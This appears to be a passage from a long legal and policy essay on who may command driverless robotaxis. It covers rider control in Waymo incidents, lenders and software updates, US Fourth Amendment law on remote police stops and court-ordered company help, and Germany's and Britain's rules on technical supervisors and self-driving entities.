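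Remote help also runs short when many cars need it at once. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warned in an analysis that there can be more requests than staff can answer, leaving riders waiting in a queue they can't see, and that cars blocking other cars make the delays worse.

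### Riders who want to leave

Slade wanted his car to stop, but other riders have been stuck in cars that wouldn't move. 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo* describes how men in San Francisco in 2024 stood in front of a Waymo to harass the woman inside, whom it calls Amina. She told them to get out of the way, and one of them gestured for her to call him. After they left, the car stayed where it was until she pressed the support button. The staff, who seemed to know about the problem already, asked if she was all right and whether she wanted the police, and the car set off again.

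The men had no authority over the car and gave it no command. They stood in front of it and relied on its programming not to hit people, which the California police had also used to stop a Tesla in 2018. Any stranger could have held the car in place this way, and its passenger couldn't make it leave. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or crept forward until the men moved.

In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, a Waymo spokesperson listed what riders can do in such cases: call 911 through the app, speak to Support, change the destination or use the Pull over button. Calling 911 or Support brings in other people, which takes time. Changing the destination is little use while somebody blocks the road, and most people in Amina's position would not want to pull over. An older Waymo help page warned riders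 who feel threatened that the car may remain stationary until the police arrive.

San Francisco Download (2026), a less reliable source, describes an attack in which a rider named Fulop spent six minutes in a stopped Waymo while support staff told him to stay inside. That may well have been good advice, as a locked car is often safer than the street. But if the rider can't drive away, staff who give that advice also need a way to get the car out.

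It would be dangerous to let a frightened rider order the car to drive at people. A milder command would have helped Amina once the men had gone. If she could have pressed "go", as riders do at the start of every trip, the car could have checked for people in its path and left only if it found none.

Other riders have complained that they couldn't get out. One group's Waymo stopped beside traffic, and its screen displayed an instruction to exit while other drivers honked. The riders asked a support agent to move the car. "We don't have a way to just physically move the cars," the agent answered, according to Futurism's *Pump the Brakes*. This fits what Waymo told the Senate about its Event Response Team, so the employee a rider reaches may have no more control over the car than the rider has.

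Waymo and the riders disagree about the rest. One of the women, Navarro, claimed that the doors unlocked only after she threatened to go live on TikTok. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* reports Waymo's claim that the riders had pressed "Pull over" themselves and that the car stopped on a 30 mph road with a sidewalk. InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude'* reports that the company denied that staff had unlocked the door remotely. Waymo says anyone can get out by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it.

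If Waymo is right, the women were never locked in, because the door would have opened on a second pull. The employee they could hear might have told them to pull again, but until they knew to do so, it made little practical difference that the door wasn't locked. An ordinary taxi's door may also need a second pull, but the driver can turn round and tell the passengers.

In another case, a Waymo drove its rider in circles around a car park. He wanted both to stop circling and to reach his destination. The car park lacked the dangers of a construction zone, but he could not get out safely while the car kept moving, so the useful command for him would have been an ordinary stop.

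### Owners, lenders and software

One possible explanation for the rider's weak position is that somebody else owns the car. A person who hires a taxi doesn't get to drive it, and Waymo's rules might seem a stricter version of the same bargain. Techdirt's *If We're Not Careful, Self-Driving Cars Will Be The Cornerstone* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who predicted years before robotaxis were common that makers would design fleet cars so that their owners could override them. He thought that riders might get an override too, like the emergency brakes that passengers can operate on Tube trains, but that an insurer could just as easily forbid it.

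Doctorow's prediction has held up well, but the override he had in mind is probably not the most powerful one. A command can stop a single car or turn it back, while a software update changes what every car will do from then on, before any rider makes a request. By 29 June 2026, Waymo had installed its construction-zone remedy on every car capable of driverless operation. That update was meant to protect people, but another could just as quietly remove a street from the map, lengthen the wait before a door unlocks or reduce the places where Pull over works.

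If a person owned a driverless car, the company that wrote its software would still decide which orders the car accepts. Owners of ordinary cars can refuse some changes by staying away from the dealer. Refusing an update to driving software would be much harder to justify, because the old version may have a dangerous fault, such as driving into construction zones. An owner would have more control than a robotaxi rider, but less than most people would expect from owning a car. The owner could choose who rides in the car and when, and could perhaps sue over an update that made it worse.

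Many car owners are still paying off their cars, so a lender also has a claim on them. In 2023, the US patent office published an application from Ford for a car that could drive itself away for repossession. The application shows what becomes possible once a car can drive with nobody in it, but it isn't evidence that Ford built such a car or planned to sell one, because companies file many applications for ideas they never use. General Motors' slowdown service begins when an owner reports a theft, whereas here the lender would give the order, and it would be used against the person who normally drives the car.

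Repossession already happens without the borrower's consent, and American lenders generally don't need a court order for it as long as they avoid a breach of the peace. But when a tow truck arrives, the borrower can come outside and object, point out that she paid on Monday, or take the child seat out of the back. If the car drives itself away at three in the morning, she has nobody to argue with. If she or her son is inside, the lender's claim to the vehicle becomes control over a person, even though she owes the lender only money and her son owes it nothing.

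A simple rule that the car may not begin such a trip with anyone inside would prevent the worst of this. Carrying it out would be somewhat harder, because the car would have to detect a sleeping child reliably. The rule also suggests that ownership should not settle the question, since an owner or lender may have every right to the car and still have no right to decide where the person in it goes.

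### How much the companies' defence covers

The companies have a strong case for keeping riders away from the driving. A passenger in the back seat sees only part of the road, while the car's sensors scan in every direction. The passenger may be drunk, blind or 14 years old (Waymo allows teenagers with linked accounts to ride alone in Phoenix), and nobody has tested whether he can drive. If he ordered a lane change and the car hit a cyclist, the company would have to answer for a decision it hadn't made. Peña testified that, by Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers over the same distance. Even half that advantage would be a reason to hesitate before letting riders interfere.

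Slade's ride counts against this argument but doesn't refute it. For those 20 seconds he understood the scene better than the software did, since he could see the signs, the lights and the police. But he couldn't have known whether stopping hard in front of a chasing patrol car was safer than driving on. And for every rider who is right about a construction zone, several may panic at a manoeuvre that is merely unfamiliar. Slade needed somebody at Waymo to take his warning seriously within a few seconds. California requires the company to answer a firefighter within 30 seconds, but section 38751 gives the rider no such right.

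The argument from training also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) describes what appears to be the Redwood City fire case, in which the highway patrol officer phoned the company's dispatch, was authorized to take the wheel, and drove the car off the freeway. Waymo is therefore willing to hand over a car when it knows who is asking and why. It could conceivably do the same for a licensed, sober rider when fire is approaching and no officer is near, but a support agent can't easily check a rider's licence or sobriety over a loudspeaker. Perhaps the risk isn't worth taking for such a rare case, but that doesn't mean riders can never be competent.

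None of these reasons has much bearing on where the rider is going. Riders don't need training or a view of the road to choose a destination, which is why the companies let them choose it. A company can reasonably refuse to drive into a flood or a riot, but refusing to take Schwartz somewhere didn't give Waymo any special claim to decide where Schwartz should go instead. Schwartz could have chosen another place, and the car could have driven there as skillfully as usual.

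The defence is weakest once the car has stopped. In its rider rules, Waymo tells people to stay inside in an emergency "unless there's an urgent need to exit", and to follow support agents' instructions. This is sensible advice, particularly beside fast traffic. A chime that warns of approaching vehicles, like the one in Navarro's car, gives the rider useful information she may not have. But if an adult has heard the warning and still wants to get out, the company's skill at driving gives it no reason to stop her, because she isn't driving anything. The case for stopping a rider is stronger if she is a child travelling alone, or if the door would open into a live freeway lane.

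Stopping falls somewhere in between, because it is a driving manoeuvre and also the rider's only way to get out. Waymo's button divides the decision sensibly by letting the rider end the trip while the car chooses a safe place to stop. This works only if the car really tries to stop soon. It would also help if the button alerted a person whenever the car couldn't stop within, say, half a minute, since the rider may have pressed it because the car had missed something.

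When police pull a Waymo over, support staff speak to the officers through the car's loudspeakers and help resolve the matter. If an officer asked the staff to keep the rider inside until a second patrol car arrived, safe driving would not justify keeping the door closed, and the company would be detaining its customer for the police.

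## Courts, warrants and the remote stop as a seizure

If a detective asks Waymo's staff to keep a rider's door shut, her request has to meet the company's own rules and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. The amendment binds the government, and courts generally apply it to a private company when its staff act on the government's behalf. If Waymo kept the door shut for its own reasons, the rider would have to rely on ordinary law, such as a claim for false imprisonment.

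### What makes a stop a seizure

The Supreme Court gave its clearest definition of a seizure in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989). A man in a stolen car fled from the police for about 20 miles at night. According to his family's lawsuit, officers parked an unlit eighteen-wheel truck across both lanes behind a bend and aimed a patrol car's headlights at him so that he couldn't see the truck. He hit it and died. The Court held that this was a seizure because the officers had ended his freedom of movement by the means they had chosen for that purpose. It left the lower court to decide whether the seizure was unreasonable.

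A stop has to be intentional to count as a seizure. The Court gave the example of an empty police car that slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall. That is an accident, not a seizure, even if the passer-by is a murderer on the run. A robotaxi that freezes because of a software fault is much the same, even if the timing helps the police. But if officers stop the wrong car, that is still a seizure, because they meant to stop it.

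*Brower* also suggests that the police can seize a person without that person knowing it. If police remotely stop a car on an empty road, the rider may think it has broken down, but the stop would still be a seizure. By contrast, when an officer only orders a person to stop, there is no seizure until the person obeys. That rule is hard to apply to a driverless car, which may stop on the officer's order even while the rider is telling it to keep going. The truck in *Brower* seems the better comparison, since it also left the driver no choice.

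Passengers have the same protection as drivers. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), a deputy sheriff stopped a car to check its registration, without adequate grounds, and recognised the passenger, Brendlin, who turned out to be wanted for a parole violation. All nine justices held that the deputy had seized Brendlin as well as the driver, because no reasonable passenger would have felt free to end the encounter and leave. Brendlin could therefore challenge the stop in court. If passengers had no such right, the police could stop cars illegally and use whatever they found against everyone except the driver.

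A footnote in *Brendlin* leaves some doubt about whether stopping a taxi or bus seizes its passengers. The Court said that their relationship with the driver differs from that in a private car, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable person in the passenger's position would feel free to end the encounter. A passenger in an ordinary cab may well assume that the police want the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver, and if the car has committed no violation, the rider is probably the person they want.

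### Which stops are reasonable

An officer needs reasonable suspicion, or specific facts suggesting that someone has broken the law or is about to, to make a brief investigative stop. She needs a stronger basis, called probable cause, to make an arrest. She generally doesn't need a warrant (a judge's written permission) for either in a public place.

An officer can't stop cars at random. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman pulled over a car to check the driver's licence and registration. He had seen no violation, and explained that he wasn't answering any other calls. The Supreme Court held that the stop was unreasonable. It objected to leaving the choice of cars entirely to the officer, but suggested that a roadblock where police question everyone might be acceptable. Police who can stop cars remotely therefore couldn't stop robotaxis at random to find out who was inside.

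The rule is much weaker than it looks, because a stop made for a valid reason is lawful even if the officer has another motive. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington became suspicious of a truck that waited too long at a stop sign. When it turned without signalling and sped off, they stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in the passenger's hands. The Court ruled unanimously that the traffic violations justified the stop, whatever the officers' motives.

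Orin Kerr, a law professor, explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How self-driving cars could determine the future of policing* that almost everyone who drives breaks some traffic rule, so an officer who wants to stop a particular car usually only has to follow it for a while. The part of the Texas Transportation Code on vehicles and traffic runs to almost 800 pages, and Dallas adds more than 200 of its own. Like Wolfe, the highway patrol commander, Kerr expected in 2017 that law-abiding cars would end such stops.

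Robotaxis make driving mistakes. UC Davis School of Law's *TechCrunch Quotes Professor Joh on Police Stops of Autonomous Vehicles* mentions an attempted police stop in San Francisco of a driverless Cruise car that had failed to turn on its headlights. Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes. Under *Whren*, an officer who sees a robotaxi make an illegal turn can presumably stop it even if her real aim is to look at the person in the back. The rider then loses his protection against the stop because of a software mistake he couldn't have prevented.

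The rider still has some protection against a long stop. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop may last only as long as its purpose requires. Normally that includes checking the driver's licence and writing a ticket. A robotaxi has no driver, and in California the officer sends a notice to the company instead. Once she has checked that the car is safe to continue, she has little left to do for the traffic stop. If she keeps the rider there for another ten minutes to ask where he has been, she should need some suspicion about him.

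### When nobody pulls the car over

*Automated Seizures* (2019), by UC Davis law professor Elizabeth Joh, considers what happens when police stop cars remotely and automatically instead of chasing them. Joh points out that many of the Supreme Court's most important Fourth Amendment cases began with minor traffic offences. A new way of stopping cars could therefore unsettle a good deal of law that has little to do with traffic.

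A remote stop might make some encounters safer. *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pearl, 2022), citing Joh, notes that police might learn a good deal about a connected car before walking up to it, which could prevent some unjustified shootings. But in an email quoted in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*, Joh warned that the benefits could be uneven, because she expected richer people to adopt the cars first and poorer people to keep driving and facing the same traffic stops as before.

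When an officer stops a car remotely, a court can ask her why she chose it. An automated system might instead stop any car whose number plate is on a list. *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) gives some support for such stops of ordinary cars. The Supreme Court allowed a deputy to stop a truck because its registered owner had lost his licence and it was reasonable to assume that the owner was driving. That assumption doesn't work for a robotaxi, whose registered owner is likely to be a company. The system would have to know who booked the ride, and that person may not be the passenger.

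Automating the stops would not get around *Prouse*. A program that halted every fiftieth robotaxi would leave the officer no discretion, but it would still stop cars without suspicion, and someone would have chosen the interval and the neighborhood.

Jordan Blair Woods (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-escalation*, makes the best case that automation could help both police and the people they stop. Woods, then a law professor at the University of Arkansas, expects fewer traffic stops, and fewer assaults with vehicles because sensors keep the cars from hitting officers. States could drop licensing requirements and drunk-driving laws for people who don't drive, along with the stops to enforce them. In Woods's earlier research, about 40 per cent of the stops that escalated into non-fatal assaults on officers involved drivers without a valid licence, and about 20 per cent involved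 drivers who seemed intoxicated. Woods also expects police to have fewer hit-and-run cases to investigate and better data about crashes.

Woods then reimagines two Supreme Court cases with driverless cars. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a deputy ended a chase by bumping the fleeing car, and the crash left its driver quadriplegic. In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), officers fired 15 shots at a fleeing car, and the driver and his passenger died. The Court found both uses of force reasonable because the drivers had endangered other people. A driverless car that kept to the speed limit and avoided collisions would have posed much less danger, so the police could not have justified force in the same way.

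This argument is persuasive, but nearly all of it depends on how the car drives by itself. Officers benefit from a car that won't ram them even without a remote switch. Woods mentions the switch only as a possibility, assuming it doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment. Woods also notes that courts might instead treat every stop of an autonomous car as reasonable because such stops seem so harmless. In a later article, *Conventional Traffic Policing in the Age of Automated Driving*, Woods (2022) warns that police might concentrate their pretextual stops on people still driving conventional cars, with Black, Latino and poorer drivers most at risk.

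### Pearl's six ways to restore the traffic stop

Pearl, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that courts should treat each level of automation separately. An officer who sees a level 2 driver reading has probable cause to stop her. At level 3, where reading may be allowed, the officer often can't tell whether the car or the human is driving. But the officer may stop the car if it swerves out of its lane, whichever is driving. Courts have never held a stop unconstitutional because the driver later turned out not to be at fault.

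Fully autonomous cars remove the confusion about who is driving, but Pearl worries that criminals could use them with very little risk of detection. If police find drugs in an empty car, there may be no one to arrest. Legally, an empty robotaxi is also the easiest to stop, because there is no person aboard to seize. The Fourth Amendment protects property too, but the company can consent to a stop of its own car, although a customer's parcel inside still belongs to the customer.

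Pearl lists six possible solutions, from the least to the most extreme:

1. States could restrict tinted windows and anything else that blocks the view into the car.
2. They could restrict who may buy or use fully autonomous cars.
3. Anyone who used such a car could count as having consented to stops and searches without suspicion.
4. The government could set up checkpoints where the cars would have to stop briefly while a dog sniffed them.
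5. Police could use the data that the cars generate, relying on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give to a company.
6. Courts could abandon the automobile exception, which lets police search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause.

The third would change remote stops the most, because it removes the need for any reason. Drunk-driving law offers a rough precedent, since states treat driving on public roads as consent to alcohol tests. But in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) the Supreme Court said that such consent has limits, and that states may not make it a crime to refuse a warrantless blood test. Being stopped and searched at any time, for no reason, seems a lot to agree to in return for a ride. A robotaxi company could put the clause in its terms of service, but a rider with no other way to travel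 would hardly be consenting freely.

The checkpoints would conflict with *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), which held that police drug checkpoints were unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the fifth proposal harder by generally requiring police to get a warrant for a week of a person's location records from a phone company. Kerr, writing before that decision, thought the traditional rule would treat trip records as the company's own. A single robotaxi trip reveals much less than a week of phone records, but a year of trips might reveal nearly as much.

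Pearl's sixth proposal, unlike most of the others, would give motorists more protection. The automobile exception to the warrant requirement dates from *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a bootlegging case, and is based on the risk that a car will drive away while the officer is looking for a judge. If the police can have a robotaxi immobilized, that reason mostly disappears. Defenders of the exception can answer that the Supreme Court has since given a second reason for it, that people expect less privacy in cars than at home. Still, a police department that asks for a remote stop partly weakens its own case for searching without a warrant.

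### Three commands

Suppose an officer asks a robotaxi company to stop a car carrying a man she suspects of burglary. An employee sends the command, the car pulls over, and a patrol car arrives two minutes later. This is almost certainly a seizure, because the officer meant to end the man's journey and keep him there. She needs reasonable suspicion but no warrant, even if the burglary happened last week. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a stop to investigate a past robbery. If she only thinks the man witnessed the burglary, she generally has no right to stop him.

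The law is less clear if no patrol car comes. The man can open the door and walk away, so he has lost his ride but perhaps not his freedom of movement. A court could say that he was no worse off than a bus passenger after a breakdown, or that the police had stopped him as surely as the truck stopped Brower, even if only until he got out. The answer might depend on where the car was, because a rider can't walk away from the middle lane of a freeway. A suspect's companion is in a similar position to Brendlin and could challenge the stop even if the police had no interest in her.

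If the police have the car drive the man to a station with the doors locked, they have in effect arrested him. In *Dunaway v. New York* (1979), detectives took a murder suspect to a police station for questioning without telling him that he was under arrest. The Supreme Court held that they still needed probable cause, and a rider locked in a robotaxi has even less choice than Dunaway had. After an arrest without a warrant, the police must normally bring the case before a judge within 48 hours.

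The manner of an arrest has to be reasonable too, and there is little law on what that requires when a driverless car takes the suspect to the station. An officer driving a prisoner there can hear him wheezing and call an ambulance, but nobody is beside the rider in a robotaxi, and the doors might stay locked after a crash. A fellow passenger is a bigger problem. The police can't lawfully take her to the station without probable cause to arrest her as well, and sharing the suspect's cab isn't enough. They would have to stop the car to let her out, so they might as well send an officer to arrest him there.

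The third command is an emergency geofencing message that turns every driverless car away from a fire. For most riders this probably isn't a seizure. They can't go down one street, but they can go almost anywhere else, as they could if the police had put up cones. In *Brendlin* the Court distinguished a passenger in a stopped car from a motorist stuck in the traffic behind it, because the officer isn't directing her authority at the motorist. The dispatcher doesn't need to suspect anyone, and requiring a warrant would make no sense.

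A rider already inside the area may have a better claim if the car carries him away from his front door and won't let him out, because an official's order has taken away his control over his movements. But a court would very likely find this reasonable while the fire was burning. His claim grows stronger with time, and keeping him aboard for an hour after the danger had passed would be hard to defend.

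The same message would need a different analysis if the police sent it to catch somebody. Suppose an officer uses a burning trash can as an excuse to halt every robotaxi in a district and look for drugs. *Whren* makes an officer's real purpose irrelevant when she stops one car for a traffic violation, but *Edmond* makes the main purpose decisive when the police stop many people without suspecting any of them, so this operation would probably be unlawful. The Court also said that the police could almost certainly use a properly limited roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or catch a dangerous criminal fleeing along a particular route. Halting the robotaxis on one road to catch an escaping gunman might therefore be lawful. But the officer's pretext matters only if a court learns why she sent the message, and section 38751 doesn't require her to record her reason.

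### When a court can make the company help

The company cooperated in all three examples. If it refuses, the police may ask a court to order it to help. Such an order would make the court another source of override commands.

The closest decision, *In the Matter of the Application of the United States* (2003), is about listening to people inside a car. It came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. The case concerned a service for luxury cars, similar to OnStar, that let an owner press a button for emergency help, directions or roadside assistance. If the car was stolen, the company could switch it to a recovery mode, in which the car called an operator who could hear everything said inside. The people in the car wouldn't know about the call.

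The FBI realised that this made the car usable as a listening device. A federal court in Nevada ordered the company to help agents listen to suspects in one of the cars, without first hearing from the company. The company obeyed the first order, which lasted 30 days, but refused the second. The judge declined to punish it for contempt but told it to comply. The company complied and appealed.

All three appeals judges agreed that the wiretap statute covered the company. The statute lets a court demand help from communication providers, landlords, custodians and any "other person" in a comparable position. The judges took "other person" to mean someone who serves the target of the surveillance and is uniquely placed to help with it. The company met both conditions, since only it could put the car into recovery mode. The judges also rejected the argument that a court could never require a company's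 staff to provide hands-on help.

The company won two to one on a narrower point. The statute requires the help to involve "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. In recovery mode the ordinary buttons stopped working. If the customer pressed the emergency button, or the airbags went off, the system sent only a tone down the line the FBI was using. An agent might not hear it, because the law required agents to stop listening when the conversation had nothing to do with the crime. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that, whatever the exact limit was, shutting a service down completely went beyond it.

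Judge Richard Tallman dissented because he thought a minimum meant the least interference needed for the surveillance, even if that was a total shutdown. He also pointed out that there was no evidence that anyone in the car had tried to use the service during the surveillance. His reading is natural, but Berzon's example of a carpenter is hard to answer. A carpenter asked to make a repair with a minimum of expense can't spend a million dollars on it merely because no cheaper repair is possible.

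The decision was a modest victory for privacy. Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003), relaying a New York Times report, noted that the decision still left eavesdropping through such systems possible. A company would lose its defence if it redesigned its service so that the emergency button kept working during eavesdropping. The judges added that the statute didn't require this company to redesign its system for the FBI.

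Federal prosecutors who wanted a court to order a robotaxi to stop would probably turn to the All Writs Act, an old and very general law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. They couldn't rely on the wiretap statute, which covers intercepting conversations. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used the All Writs Act to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court stressed that the company was closely connected to the matter, the FBI needed its help, and the order placed little burden on it. All of this could be true of a robotaxi company that receives an arrest warrant for one of its riders, because its car is carrying the rider, nobody else can easily send the stop command, and sending it takes a few seconds.

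The company could reply that a stop ends the rider's service completely. The Ninth Circuit majority took *New York Telephone* to mean that a citizen's duty to help the police didn't extend that far. Tallman answered that the Supreme Court had considered only the disruption to the company's own operations, and the majority agreed that the All Writs Act and the wiretap statute work differently. So the case doesn't rule out a court-ordered stop. The case is a stronger argument against an order that also disables the car's emergency call or its link to support staff, because a rider who fell ill couldn't use the car to call for help.

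California may have unintentionally made such orders easier to get. The company in Nevada could argue that its system wasn't built for the FBI's purpose, but a robotaxi company can't argue that about stopping a car, because section 38751 already requires its staff to be able to do it. The legislature was thinking of fires and blocked fire engines, but a prosecutor with a warrant could point out that the company already has everything it needs to comply.

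### Permission first, or review later

A judge can prevent a bad override if police need approval in advance, but a judge who reviews it afterwards knows what actually happened and can't undo it. The Constitution mostly leaves the police free to stop people on the street without prior approval, and there are good practical reasons for that. For example, an officer who sees a robotaxi carrying an armed man towards a school can't wait for a judge's approval.

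Many overrides are less urgent than that. Most states let officers apply for some warrants by telephone or electronically, and a judge may answer fairly quickly. Waiting is also easier with a robotaxi than with an ordinary car, because the company knows where it is and the rider can't use it to flee. If the police want to arrest a man for last month's fraud, an officer can usually ask for the warrant while the car is still on its way and meet him at his destination.

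A judge asked for prior approval normally hears only from the police, as happened in Nevada, and may approve nearly everything. A warrant can also do harm if officers treat it as permission for things the judge never considered, such as taking the suspect's girlfriend along. But to apply, the officer must at least write down her reasons before she knows what the stop will reveal, which makes it harder to invent better ones later.

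Court review often comes too late, and sometimes it doesn't come at all. The surveillance orders in the Ninth Circuit case had all expired before the court ruled, almost a year after it heard arguments. It decided the case anyway, because the FBI was likely to seek similar orders against the same company and each would expire before an appeal could finish. A rider seeking a court order against future stops would have more trouble. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop couldn't get an order against the practice, because he couldn't show they were likely to do it to him again. The company is therefore better placed than its riders to challenge a pattern of remote stops, though it also has to get along with the police.

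The usual remedies for an illegal stop help some riders much more than others. If the police find drugs, the rider can ask the court to exclude the evidence. An innocent rider has no evidence to exclude. She can sue, but the damages for a 20-minute delay are small, and officers have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The first riders to sue over a remote stop of a driverless car may find that no earlier case is close enough. A rider who thinks her car broke down won't know she has a reason to sue.

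The case for prior approval is strongest where an override restricts the rider most and the police have time to ask. Locking a rider in and driving her to a police station nearly always meets both conditions. A brief stop usually doesn't, and neither does a message closing streets around a fire, so those will have to be reviewed afterwards. Wiretap law already has a compromise for emergencies. Certain senior officials may authorise surveillance before a judge has approved it, for instance if lives are in danger, but they must apply for an order within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, and the people named in the application must receive notice. A similar rule for redirecting robotaxis would let the police act at once when a life depended on it, and ensure that the rider found out who had redirected the car.

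## German, British and UN rules on who answers for the vehicle

Traffic law generally requires a driver to obey the police and answer for any damage. For driverless cars, Germany and Britain created new legal roles instead, and the rider has little or no responsibility under either system. The United Nations is preparing common technical rules for the cars, but these rules leave most questions about responsibility to each country.

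### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021 Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (German Federal Ministry of Justice, 1909). These sections allow a car to operate without a driver inside an area that the responsible authority has approved. Each car must have a technical supervisor, who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must be a natural person, not a company, though a company can employ the supervisor.

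The supervisor doesn't drive. Slides from the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) list "no remote driving" among the law's starting points, and describe the supervision as in line with the Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty on road traffic. (Germany has treated remote driving separately. A draft ordinance from the German Federal Government (2024) covers it and leaves the rules on driverless cars unchanged.)

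If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the car may not break traffic law on its own initiative. It must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights, a state the Act calls a minimal-risk condition. It then proposes a way past and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it wouldn't endanger traffic.

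When the car can't handle a situation for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre herself. The car must check that the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone before carrying it out, and must stop safely if it would. German law requires this design, while Waymo chose a similar one for its remote assistants.

The supervisor must also deactivate the car when it signals that this is necessary, respond to its status reports, and contact the people inside immediately when it enters a minimal-risk condition. She doesn't have to watch it continuously. All her duties start with something the car does, so she may have no duty to act if it doesn't detect a problem. Sections 1d to 1l set no deadline for her to answer a police officer, while California's law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

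The Act gives riders more control. The people inside a driverless car, as well as its supervisor, must be able to deactivate it at any time. Riders don't have to give a reason, whereas Waymo's terms of service restrict when a rider may press Pull over. After deactivation, the car must reach the safest available place before it stops, so Elliot Slade's Waymo might have continued through the construction zone under this rule too. Any one passenger in a shared shuttle can also end the journey for everyone else.

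The keeper, the person or firm that runs the vehicle on its own account, must maintain the self-driving equipment and make sure the supervisor's tasks get done. The keeper must also take out liability insurance for the supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021). The maker must assess the car's risks and offer training to the people who operate it. The maker must also prove to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, for as long as the car is in use, that the car's electronics are secure against attack. If the maker detects tampering, it must tell the authorities immediately.

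These duties suit a bus company much better than a family. The German government's bill assumed that private citizens wouldn't be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future. But the law doesn't exclude them, and vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, objected that it covered private keepers unnecessarily. A family with a driverless car would need a qualified supervisor on call, and would probably have to buy that service from the maker or a fleet company, whose employee could then switch off the family's car.

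The Act also requires the car to stop safely if its radio link to the supervisor breaks, or if someone gains unauthorised access to the link. This prevents a hacker from driving off with the passengers, but it also means that someone with a radio jammer could stop a car without authority or much skill. An overloaded mobile network could stop a whole fleet, which might have made San Francisco's blackout worse.

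### The Ethics Commission on central control

In June 2017, four years before Germany passed these sections, a federal Ethics Commission gave the transport ministry 20 ethical rules for automated and connected driving. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Under one of the rules, the complete networking and central control of all vehicles is ethically questionable if, and to the extent that, such a system can't safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles.

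This is a condition rather than a ban. A dispatcher who closes three blocks around a fire is far from having central control of all vehicles. The European police network's plan to put a stopping device in every new car would have come closer, and its critics had already raised concerns about hacking and privacy.

Another rule requires that people be able to tell whether a car is driverless or has a driver who remains responsible and can overrule it. If it has a driver, the controls must make clear at all times who is responsible for what, and the system should keep a record of how that responsibility was divided, especially when control passes between human and machine.

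The commission was thinking mainly of a person who takes back the wheel. In a robotaxi, control may pass between the software, a supervisor and a police officer without the rider seeing it. The commission's reasoning would also support a display that shows the rider who is in control. Sections 1d to 1l don't require one, although the supervisor's duty to contact the people inside after a safe stop should eventually give them an explanation.

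### What Germany records, and for whom

Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper must store. The last is "commands and information" sent to the vehicle from outside, which covers a remote order to stop. The list also includes the car's position and speed, the times when its self-driving function was turned on and off, and the times when the supervisor approved a manoeuvre.

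It is less clear whether the keeper must store all of this continuously. A separate paragraph lists four occasions when the data "are to be stored": when the supervisor intervenes, an accident or near-accident occurs, the car swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, or something disrupts operations. If those occasions limit the general duty, a command that the car obeyed smoothly could go unrecorded unless it came from the supervisor. If they only add to that duty, the keeper has to store every command.

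The Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect the data when it needs them to monitor safety, and may also ask for the supervisor's name and qualifications. The authority that approves the operating area has similar access for its own work. Both must delete the data once they no longer need them, and no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service. Section 1g sets no storage period for the keeper. A keeper could argue that it may delete its copy before anybody asks for it, but the duty to hand data to the authorities on request would be pointless if keepers could delete the data immediately.

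A person with a claim arising from an accident can ask the keeper for the relevant data. A rider who was taken to the wrong side of town but not hurt can't use that right, though European data protection law might let her ask for the data about her. Section 1g doesn't list the police among those who may read the record, but prosecutors may be able to obtain it under their ordinary powers.

### Britain's companies and the user-in-charge

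Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching it in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a remote driver ready to brake therefore fails, even if its front seats are empty.

Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the car drives, usually the maker or the software developer. Some cars will also have a user-in-charge, a person who sits where she could take control but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, she is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If it runs a red light, the company must answer to the regulator. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must take over when the car gives her a proper warning.

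Nobody aboard a robotaxi is in charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey and detect and respond to problems. The same company can be both the authorised entity and the licensed operator.

The British roles therefore belong mostly to companies, while Germany requires a person the authorities can identify. An employee of a British operator may do much the same work as a German technical supervisor, but the Act makes the employer responsible.

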